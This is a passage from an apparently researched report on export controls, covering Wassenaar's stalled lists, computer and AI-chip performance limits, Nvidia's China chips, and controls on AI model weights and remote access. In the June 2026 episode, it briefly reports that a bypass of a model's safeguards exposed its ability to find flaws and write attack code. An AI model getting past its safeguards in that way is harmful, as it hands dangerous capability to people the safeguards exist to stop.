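The 2025 update took legal force just under six months after the states made their commitments, whereas a normal Wassenaar proposal needs a year or more. The six months understate the time the EU needed, because they leave out the earlier discussions in Wassenaar and the 16 months between the Commission's suggestion of the legal route and the states' commitments. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that this was the first time since the invasion that the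 Commission had acted without international consensus.

The new entries look like ordinary ones, except that a number in the 500s marks an item that the EU controls without a regime's agreement. Quantum computers, for example, are under 4A506, which sets its limits by the number of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) and their error rate. Another entry covers the refrigerators that keep such machines cold. According to the slides in *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*, it includes those that can hold 0.1 kelvin or lower for more than 48 hours while providing a specified cooling power.

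The numbering also shows which items had been held up. The Australia Group had already agreed to control peptide synthesisers in 2024, so they were not among these items, although summaries of the 2025 update often list them beside quantum computers.

Countries outside the EU have adopted similar controls. New Zealand introduced national controls on materials processing, electronics and computers on 30 October 2025, according to the University of Liège (2025). Britain brought in its own 500-series entries on 16 December, as Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) reports. Norway bases one of its own lists on the EU list, so it will probably follow the 2026 changes too, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026).

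### Expelling Russia and admitting Montenegro

Some officials have considered a more direct remedy, a "Wassenaar minus one". At a meeting of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council in January 2024, they discussed whether to exclude Russia or carry on without it. Exclusion needs every member's agreement, and Russia is not expected to vote for its own removal or to leave. The other 41 members could in principle found a new body, as CoCom's members did in the 1990s, but each, including India, South Africa and Türkiye, would have to decide whether to join. If the new body kept the consensus rule, a later dispute could block its decisions too.

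According to SIPRI, proposals for alternative arrangements have won little support. One likely reason is that governments can get much of what they wanted from a new body by adopting matching national controls, without leaving the existing one.

National controls can't help a country whose admission is blocked. Montenegro began trying to join about ten years ago, and its government says it now meets all the formal conditions. In a document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), the government says Russia has been obstructing the admission of new members for some time. The Russian embassy did not respond to questions. The European Commission has reported that a participating country it did not name is also blocking Albania.

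Wassenaar membership is one of Montenegro's tasks for joining the EU, so Russia can also delay a small part of that process. No government could have stopped Montenegro and Albania from adhering to the Australia Group in 2025 in the same way.

### Does Wassenaar still work?

The Wassenaar plenaries of 2022, 2023 and 2024 all adopted new controls, so Helder, a trade lawyer, goes too far in writing that Russia has consistently vetoed additions to the list since 2022. But Helder's broader diagnosis of a "growing dysfunction" in bodies that decide by consensus has support. The European Commission says the regimes made few changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour made agreement difficult, and the items Wassenaar failed to add include some that its members most wanted to control. Wassenaar is failing at part of its main job, since it can revise its laser entry but can't list quantum computers.

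SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter summary from its 2026 yearbook, is less pessimistic. It describes regimes that are under strain but still make incremental updates and hold technical discussions, while a growing number of states adopt the contested controls themselves. On this view, Wassenaar remains useful even when a proposal fails, because specialists from many countries test ideas there before governments act on them. The chapter also notes that nobody has made a significant effort to dismantle the existing instruments.

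The record up to 2024 fits SIPRI's account better, although the 2025 plenary weakens that fit because it seems to have produced only revisions and removals. SIPRI's account also depends on governments continuing to send their specialists, and Russia is not the only problem. In March 2025 the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back contact with foreign governments. If the United States, which drafts many of the controls, stops taking part, the smaller groups will have less shared work to build on.

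### The Australia Group without Russia

According to SIPRI, Russia has vetoed new entries in all three regimes it belongs to: Wassenaar, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime. It has no veto in the Australia Group, which it never joined.

| | Is Russia a member? | Can one member stop a new entry? | Recent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Yes | Yes | Revisions every year; several major additions blocked since 2022 |
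| Nuclear Suppliers Group and Missile Technology Control Regime | Yes | Yes | Russian vetoes on new entries |
| Australia Group | No | Yes | New entries and tighter thresholds |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | No, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it | Novichoks added in 2019 |

The Australia Group has continued to tighten its lists. Its members recently extended controls on automated machines that build DNA and RNA to those that can make continuous chains of more than 500 bases, the units of the genetic code. The previous threshold was 1,500. They also added another precursor for chemical weapons. At their plenary in June 2026, according to the Australia Group, they discussed weapons proliferation by Russia, Iran and North Korea and called for strict controls on exports of chloropicrin. Wassenaar's members probably couldn't agree on a similar statement, because Russia is a member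 and could block it.

Russia's absence is probably only part of the explanation. The Australia Group handles far fewer proposals, and its members agree unusually firmly that nobody should have the weapons in question. Wassenaar's members all have armies that want better lasers, sensors and computers, so even allies have more to disagree about. The Australia Group's rules would also protect it no better than Wassenaar's against a hostile member. The Convention is better evidence that a voting rule can overcome a veto, because Russia is a member but the others can outvote it.

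### When the lists diverge

States outside Wassenaar have long been able to copy its lists, and the Arrangement briefs 45 partner countries on them. Molnár (2026), the head of the Arrangement's secretariat, called the lists "a global standard" and "a public good" in an August 2026 speech, *General Debate Statement*. A government that copies the Wassenaar dual-use list today will not get the entry for quantum computers. It can copy the EU's public version instead, but it now has to choose between standards that used to be largely the same.

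Differences between national controls can also let companies avoid them. The Commission has warned of "forum shopping" within the EU, where a company moves an item to a member state that does not control it and exports it from there. The common list of 2025 removed this opportunity for the items it covers, but more than half the member states still have additional controls of their own, whose wording may differ.

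The effect on legitimacy is harder to judge. Many developing countries distrust Wassenaar, but its members include Russia, India and South Africa as well as Western states, so an entry that all of them have accepted is difficult to dismiss as a Western trade weapon. The new EU entries apply to every destination outside the EU, so they do not single out Russia or China. But some legal experts see the 2025 update as a step towards using export controls for economic security as well as non-proliferation.

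China has extended its controls on critical minerals far beyond the regimes' lists and has used them to respond to American restrictions and tariffs. Western governments can still object that China explains its controls poorly or makes them broader than security requires, but they have a weaker case if their only complaint is that the controls go beyond what the regimes agreed.

Exporters have to check more lists, and the lists may change at different times. In November 2026 the EU narrowed its controls on know-how for quantum computers. It still controls the computers and the technology for making their qubit devices, but a general entry no longer covers the technology for developing the complete machine. A company with engineers in Germany and Britain has to check whether the British list has changed too before its engineers share a design with a customer abroad.

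## Setting a performance limit on computers and AI chips

Numerical limits on quantum computers are new, but governments have set limits for ordinary computers since the 1980s, and the machines have repeatedly outgrown them.

### A measure invented for the list

CoCom tied its definition of a controlled computer to what its members thought the Soviet Union could build. According to Evans, it had to rewrite the definition regularly during the 1980s because new designs kept falling outside the text. It eventually settled on "composite theoretical performance" (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). CoCom invented this measure for the list and no company used it, so manufacturers had to take extra measurements during production just to find out whether a computer needed a licence.

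The Wassenaar Arrangement inherited composite theoretical performance (CTP) when computers were improving almost exponentially. A change to the limit took about two years to go from proposal to national law, and performance was likely to double in that time. Members did not want to hold back ordinary sales, so they had to guess how high to set the limit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that CTP also ranked computers badly. The US government cared most about vector computers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once and are good at large scientific simulations. CTP arguably understated their performance. It overstated the performance of machines built from cheap processors by up to a factor of two, because it counted the short calculations that such processors use for sound and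 video. People had suggested alternatives since 1999, from counting processors to measuring memory and connection speeds, but these either raised new problems of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers.

Even with a better formula, users could link ordinary computers that each fell below the limit into a supercomputer as large as they liked. Evans writes that by this stage almost everyone could interpret the entry, but it no longer described anything meaningful. Members kept a reduced control on large single purchases of hardware and paid more attention to the software that makes networked computers work together.

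### Adjusted Peak Performance

In December 2005 Wassenaar members replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance, or APP, which is still the measure in Category 4 of the dual-use list. The formula adds up the weighted speeds of a computer's processors:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak speed, the number of 64-bit additions and multiplications it can complete in one cycle divided by the length of the cycle. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The Bureau called 0.3 a rough approximation of how the two types compared over a range of applications. The result is in Weighted TeraFLOPS (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second.

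Suppose a computer has 100 processors that share memory, each running at 2.5 billion cycles a second and completing eight operations per cycle. Each processor performs 20 billion operations a second, so the computer performs 2 trillion. The computer scores 0.6 WT with ordinary processors and 1.8 WT with vector processors. The limit agreed in 2005 was 0.75 WT, so only the vector machine would have needed a licence.

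The United States had proposed 0.75 WT partly because China had already built clusters of ordinary processors that ranked among the world's fastest computers. Controlling a level of performance that China could reach without imports would have achieved little. Members later raised the limit to 3 WT, then 29 WT, and the list that the European Commission adopted in 2025 set it at 70 WT. The limit had risen to 93 times the original figure in at most 19 years, doubling about every three years.

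The formula leaves out networked processors and calculations on short numbers, both of which matter for AI. Exporters do not add together processors that are connected only by a network, so a hall of networked servers has no combined score. A related entry covers some equipment for linking computers at more than 2 gigabytes a second, with exceptions. Exporters also count only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long. A processor that cannot do these scores zero, however fast it is at the calculations on shorter numbers that AI mostly uses. Ignoring those calculations made sense in 2005, because every cheap processor could do them.

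### How far behind a limit starts

If computer performance doubles every D months and a change to the limit takes L months to reach national law, computers will be 2^(L/D) times as fast when the new limit first applies as when the government proposed it. Evans's figure of about two years gives L = 24. Computers would then be twice as fast if D is 24 and four times as fast if D is 12.

Some Wassenaar changes have reached US and EU rules faster. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002), predecessor of the Bureau of Industry and Security, published computer controls in March 2002 that Wassenaar had agreed in December 2000. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) shows that the EU list of November 2025 drew on a Wassenaar list dated 5 December 2024. The table applies the formula to these cases.

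| Change | L in months | Factor if D = 24 | Factor if D = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical Wassenaar change, counted from the proposal | 24 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| US computer controls of 2002, counted from the agreement | 15 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| EU list of 2025, counted from the agreement | 11 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| US adoption of APP in 2006, counted from the agreement | 4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The last three rows understate the lag because they leave out the negotiations, which take about nine months in Wassenaar's yearly cycle. National politics can add further delay. A 1997 US law required the president to report to Congress 60 days before raising the computer limit for certain countries. Wassenaar agreed to raise the limit in December 2009, but the report did not go to Congress until 7 February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

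The gap also keeps growing until the next revision. A limit that stays in force for R months ends up out of date by a factor of 2^((L+R)/D). With L at 24 and R at 36, that factor is almost 6 if performance doubles every two years (D = 24) and 32 if it doubles every year (D = 12).

Negotiators can allow for progress by setting the limit according to the performance they expect in a few years. In 2005 they set the limit for computer software and technology at 0.04 weighted teraflops (WT) because they expected chips scoring 0.0384 WT to be in production by the end of 2007. This works only if they predict the rate of progress correctly. If they allow for performance to double in two years and it quadruples, the limit will be too low by a factor of two. Overestimating progress by the same factor would free computers twice as powerful as they intended from control.

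How much the lag matters depends on the aim of the limit. If a weapons designer needs a fixed amount of computing power, a limit set at that level stays correct as computers improve, although it becomes harder to enforce. A limit meant to keep a rival a few years behind has to change as the technology improves.

### The American limits on AI chips

The best-known limits on AI chips are American national rules, not Wassenaar controls, so the United States could adopt them without Russia's agreement and without waiting for Wassenaar's yearly cycle. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced them on 7 October, and the main chip entry took effect two weeks later.

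A chip fell under that entry, 3A090, if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*. This speed matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. The chip's processing speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processed, also had to be at least 4,800. Many chips run twice as fast on numbers half as long, so this product is about the same at either length.

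The same rule controlled exports intended for supercomputers in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations a second) at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, according to JD Supra. APP doesn't give a total for a hall of networked servers, but the supercomputer definition can cover one. The volume limit excludes computers scattered around a country.

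Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon made versions for China that fell just outside the October 2022 limits. Its A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The A800, made for China, had the same processing speed but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was a similar modification of the more powerful H100. The A800 and H800 could be sold to China without a licence because the limits applied only to chips that met both the processing and data-exchange conditions.

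A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap. It dropped the connection speed criterion and kept the score, now called total processing performance (TPP). It also added performance density, TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density test, a buyer could get the same computing power by combining a larger number of small chips, each below the TPP limit.

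A chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls a range below these levels a "gray zone", in which the exporter had to notify the government before a sale. This zone covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to 5.92.

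Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. The scores below use the speeds and chip areas that Nvidia published or the trade press reported.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Density | Under the October 2022 limits | Under the October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
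| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

The H20's TPP was 32 points below the start of the grey zone, and its density of 2.9 was just under the alternative threshold of 3.2.

The United States still uses TPP. In November 2026 the Bureau released a rule on remote access to chips, which applies to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. That is roughly 16,000 TPP per chip, which agrees with the table. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same TPP, because the formula does not include memory.

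### Licensing the H20 and H200

The government can require a licence even for a chip below the limit. In April 2025 the United States imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20, and Nvidia disclosed a $5.5 billion charge linked to the controls, according to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The government imposed the requirement by notifying Nvidia, without changing the TPP limits. The requirement also applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory or connection speed, neither of which counts towards TPP. A few months later the government cleared the H20 for sale to China again.

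In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped the previous administration's much broader rule on AI chips but kept the existing limits for China, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. In December, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, although the chip's TPP is more than three times the limit. The Bureau kept the limit but changed how it decided on licences. A January 2026 rule replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

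The conditions had little to do with performance. Sales to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity the company shipped to American customers or use up production capacity those customers needed. Buyers had to have compliance procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The United States also charged a 25 per cent tariff on eligible H200s that entered the country on their way to China.

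Sales of Nvidia's H200 chips started slowly. By February 2026 Nvidia had a US licence to export a small number of them but did not know whether China would let them in, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. By May the United States had approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says they held off buying after guidance from the Chinese government, which reportedly feared that the chips contained hidden vulnerabilities.

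Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of its licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November the company said it was no longer shipping such chips to China, and gave no reason. By then, about 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to import them. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* attributes Beijing's restrictions to its wish to depend less on American technology.

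The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chips when Trump approved its sale to China in December 2025. By November 2026 it was two generations behind, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The United States never approved sales there of Blackwell, the generation after Hopper.

### Did the limits slow Chinese AI?

One argument that the limits worked is that Chinese companies tried hard to get around the shortage. Smugglers brought in some chips, and other companies rented computing power abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there served customers in China. Companies would hardly have done this if Chinese chips had been as good and plentiful. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese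 AI company DeepSeek, said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

Critics of the limits can also cite DeepSeek, which reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia had designed to fit the October 2022 limits. V3 drew worldwide attention for its low training cost. Critics also argue that the limits encouraged China to build its own industry. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, Chinese firms stepped up work on their own AI chips after 2022, and Huawei's Ascend 910C made significant progress but still trailed Nvidia's chips in absolute performance. Officials in Washington seem to have accepted part of this argument, since they hoped H200 sales would slow China's push for independence. Nvidia's executives have made the same argument, but they had a large market to regain.

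The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The limits could have made computing power scarcer for Chinese AI developers while giving Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have lost to Nvidia. The evidence fits both effects fairly well, but it does not show how much faster Chinese AI would have developed without the limits. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that the first version of the limits allowed, so the model is a poor test of tight controls. Since 2026 it has also been harder to attribute a shortage to US limits alone, because China has been keeping out chips that the United States was willing to license.

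### What a numerical limit can do

A numerical limit is easy to apply when it uses figures that companies already publish. An exporter can work out the TPP of an A100 from its data sheet with one multiplication, and a licensing officer in another country will get the same answer. CTP was just as precise but much less practical, because manufacturers had to collect data specially for it. Of the five tests for partition by list, a good numerical limit does best on definition.

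A clear limit also lets designers know exactly how much performance they have to remove. The A800 and H20 were lawful products, and a limit is partly meant to make companies sell weaker chips. But it works less well when a company can reduce the measured property and keep most of what the buyer wants. The A800 lost a third of its connection speed and none of its processing speed. The H20 was cut further, to less than a sixth of the H100's TPP, but it kept fast memory, which is valuable for running a finished model.

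Limits also need constant updating. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's copy of the dual-use list cites six amending notices between 2009 and 2025 for a single line, the limit for certain computer software. Officials sometimes forget to update a figure. The main American computer limit rose from 260 to 2,000 MTOPS in 1998 and later rose again, but one rule still used a level of 500, which the Bureau admitted it had repeatedly overlooked. As late as 2006, a separate American anti-terrorism control started at 6 MTOPS, roughly the performance of an Intel 386, which first went on sale in 1985.

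## Software, know-how and AI models

Each additional AI chip has to be manufactured, but anyone with a design file or program can copy it at almost no cost and send it abroad without any goods crossing a border. Officials call this intangible technology transfer, which includes emails, downloads, lectures, training courses and remote access to a computer in another country. Customs officers have no shipment to inspect, so governments have to rely on investigations and specialised audits, according to a 2026 SIPRI backgrounder on export controls for AI.

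### Which knowledge needs a licence

On Wassenaar's lists, technology means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. It can be technical data, such as blueprints, formulae and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) opens its nine dual-use categories with a General Technology Note that applies to all of them. In the text published by Global Affairs Canada, Canada's foreign ministry, the note controls technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item.

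"Required" technology covers only the information responsible for achieving or exceeding the performance that puts an item on the list. For example, the EU now controls one common class of industrial laser from 2 kilowatts upwards. If an engineer devises a cooling method that takes such a laser from 1.5 to 2.5 kilowatts, the method is required technology, but the drawings of the casing are not, even though the laser needs one. The cooling method stays controlled even when it is used in a smaller, unlisted laser.

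The note exempts three kinds of information. The first is information in the public domain, which people can pass on without any restriction except copyright. The second is basic scientific research, which aims mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles rather than a specific practical goal. The third is the minimum information a patent application needs. A separate General Software Note exempts programs on general sale, such as those that shops sell from stock to anyone.

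These exemptions spare most libraries, universities and software shops from export checks. They apply regardless of how dangerous the information is, so a textbook needs no licence even if it helps a weapons maker. An unpublished note about a listed item may need one even if it would help hardly anyone.

### A licence to publish a flu paper

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, led a team that made an H5N1 bird flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets. A ferret's airways resemble a human's, so the virus might also have spread between people. The team wanted to publish its methods in the American journal *Science*.

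The EU's dual-use rules cover dangerous flu viruses and related technical data. In March 2012, the Dutch government wrote to the lower house of parliament that anyone exporting the virus from the EU, or passing on detailed information about it, needed a licence. Fouchier considered this censorship. According to GBH (2012), he had thought of sending the paper to *Science* without permission, because applying would set a precedent. *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (Arms Control Law, 2015) reports that he risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000.

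He applied for the licence under protest on 24 April 2012. The responsible minister granted it three days later, after considering favourable advice from an American biosecurity board, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012).

Erasmus then went to court to establish that it had never needed the licence. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, it argued that the work was basic research, because Fouchier wanted to understand how H5N1 could come to spread among mammals, and that his methods were already in the public domain. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. It held that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal", so the work went beyond basic research. In July 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without settling whether Erasmus had needed a licence. It held that the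 lower court should not have taken the case, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it.

The district court's reasoning shows how little the word "basic" helps to classify research. Fouchier wanted to learn what lets the virus spread, and he found out by making one that did. A lawyer can call the experiment basic research because of its aim or applied research because of its product. The same argument could be made about much of laboratory biology.

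Licensing is also poorly suited to publication. A licensing officer normally assesses a particular buyer, but a journal article is available to anyone. If the officer approves publication, the information is permanently released into the public domain, where the controls no longer apply. Refusal keeps it from everyone, including vaccine researchers. The Dutch government had considered circulating the full findings to a limited group, but someone would have to decide who belongs to the group and prevent its members from sharing the findings.

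### Intrusion software

In December 2013, Wassenaar members agreed to control products for breaking into computers, in response to reports that companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

To count as intrusion software under the new entries, software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective measures. It also had to extract or alter data, or change the normal path of a program so that it would run instructions from outside. Members controlled the systems and programs that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

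Security researchers objected mainly to the control on technology. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes a short piece of code to prove that an attacker could use it, then sends the code and an explanation to the program's maker. Such code often gets past a protective measure and makes the program run instructions supplied from outside, which fits the definition of intrusion software. The explanation could therefore count as technology for developing such software. If the researcher worked in Berlin and the maker was in California, sending the report was an export. The public-domain exemption rarely helped, because researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the maker has repaired it.

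The United States published a draft rule in May 2015 that made these fears more concrete. It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, and officials would normally have refused licences for products that used flaws still unknown to the software's maker. Security companies, researchers and large technology firms sent hundreds of pages of criticism. One concern was that a multinational company might need a licence to discuss a flaw with its own staff abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security withdrew the draft, and the US government went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate the text.

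In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the technology controls. Vulnerability disclosure covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response covers exchanging information needed to deal with an attack. Members also narrowed the software entry from programs that "communicate with" intrusion software to those that command and control it. The United States did not issue its own rule until October 2021, nearly eight years after the original agreement.

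The exemptions leave the technical definition largely unchanged and depend on who receives the information and why. A researcher can freely send a file to the company that will repair the flaw, but may need a licence to send the same file to a spyware firm. An official can therefore no longer classify the file just by reading it. Members had tried to define harmful knowledge by its technical features, but found that defenders need the same knowledge, so they used its purpose instead. The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion separates lawful from unlawful chemicals in much the same way.

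### How the ordinary lists apply to AI models

An AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Wassenaar has no general entry for AI models. A government can still control a model as software if it was specially designed or modified for a listed item, or as technology if it is required for such an item.

SIPRI's backgrounder applies these two tests to the parts of an AI system. Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely count as required technology, and most developers share them openly. Training data can be more specific. Raw photographs have many uses, but a set selected and labelled to teach a missile to recognise ships is clearly intended for weapons use, and so is the model trained on it. Arms manufacturers often prepare their own data, which makes such models easier to classify.

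A general-purpose language model is much harder to classify. It may help an engineer with a listed radar, but it also helps with unrelated tasks such as tax returns, and it was not designed for radar work. Catch-all controls apply if the exporter knows that the model is going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or to a military user in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. SIPRI suggests that governments publish how they interpret the two tests, name the uses of AI that need strict control, and consider new entries for sensitive systems such as facial recognition. It also warns that controls on all widely useful models and data would seriously disrupt trade and AI development.

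### The American control on weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to list general-purpose models directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, created entry 4E091 for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations.

A developer with 25,000 H100 chips, running at an assumed 40 per cent of their full speed of 989 trillion operations a second, would need about 117 days to reach the threshold:

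10^26 ÷ (25,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 10.1 million seconds

The Bureau used training computation as a proxy for ability because models of a given design tend to perform better when trained with more of it. It expected models above the threshold to make dangerous activities significantly easier. It chose to control weights because most other parts of a model are public or fairly easy to reconstruct. Someone who has the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily than someone who can only send it questions.

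Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination, and officials would normally have refused it. The main exception let companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries and territories hold the weights in most of the world if they met security conditions. The rule also covered foreign models trained on chips made with American technology. It placed no new restriction on access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers use a model while the weights stay on the developer's computers.

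Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were exempt at any size. The Bureau knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged that, for the time being, their benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks. Users could also train an open model further without making it a controlled item, provided the additional training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of a figure tied to the best open model, whichever was higher.

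The same figure set a floor for closed models. The entry did not apply to a closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published model on widely used tests. The Bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal weights weaker than those they could download for free. The floor was a clever way to keep the limit from becoming outdated, since it would have risen without a new rule. But any developer, including one in a country the rule was meant to keep behind, could have raised it by publishing a stronger model.

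None of this took practical effect. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration told enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the entry remained in the regulations until a rule removing it took effect on 19 November 2026.

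### Eighteen days in June 2026

While entry 4E091 was still in the regulations but not being used, the Commerce Department controlled two AI models by letter. On 12 June 2026 it told the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). American law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export".

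Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it believed the government was reacting to a narrow method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It said the method had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find, and that recalling models by this standard would halt nearly all new releases. The company had a commercial interest in that argument. Press reports described a more serious bypass that gave researchers unrestricted access to the model's ability to find unknown flaws and write working attack code.

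Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies several legal problems with the letter. American export law, like Wassenaar, defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name one. The Department also treated API access as an export, although the Bureau had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. One of the two powers the Department cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreigner.

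On 26 June the Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it dropped the requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then a customer with employees in Canada had sued.

The control in the letter applied the same evening, while a Wassenaar proposal takes at least a year to reach national law. But the letter gave no threshold, so other developers could not tell which of their models might be controlled next. Its first version also reached far more people than the government turned out to need. Mayer Brown suggests that officials could identify the technical properties that concern them and publish an entry in a temporary category that American law already provides for new items.

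### Renting chips

A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips may be able to rent them in a data centre in Malaysia. The chips stay there while the company sends in its data and gets back a trained model. For years the US Bureau of Industry and Security advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau regulate such access as it regulates exports. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*.

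The administration went ahead without it. The rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more than the permitted amount of computing power. The rule also covers companies based in Macau and in other countries under American arms embargoes. Exporters must ask who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the operator will not tell them, the Bureau presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. Operators cannot stay under the limit by dividing a customer's work among linked sites.

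The controls also apply after delivery. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs authorisation if it later rents more than the permitted amount to such customers, even though its chips have not moved. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, provided the exporter reports them.

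The limit of 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100 chips, is far below what frontier training needs. At 40 per cent of full speed, those chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore also applies to customers who run finished models or train small ones. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Diffusion rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power as a low-volume order without a licence.

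WilmerHale also doubts that the Bureau has the authority for everything in the rule. The Bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the new power. Its authority is clearer for requiring a licence to ship chips than for treating a new customer as a "transfer" of chips that do not move.

### Should models be on a list?

One argument for listing the most advanced closed models is that a government would have only a few companies to supervise, because training such models takes thousands of advanced chips and months of work. These companies set a computing budget before training begins, so they know in advance whether a model will cross a computing threshold. They also have commercial reasons to guard the weights. An exporter could apply the control list entry as easily as a chip limit, without testing what the model can do.

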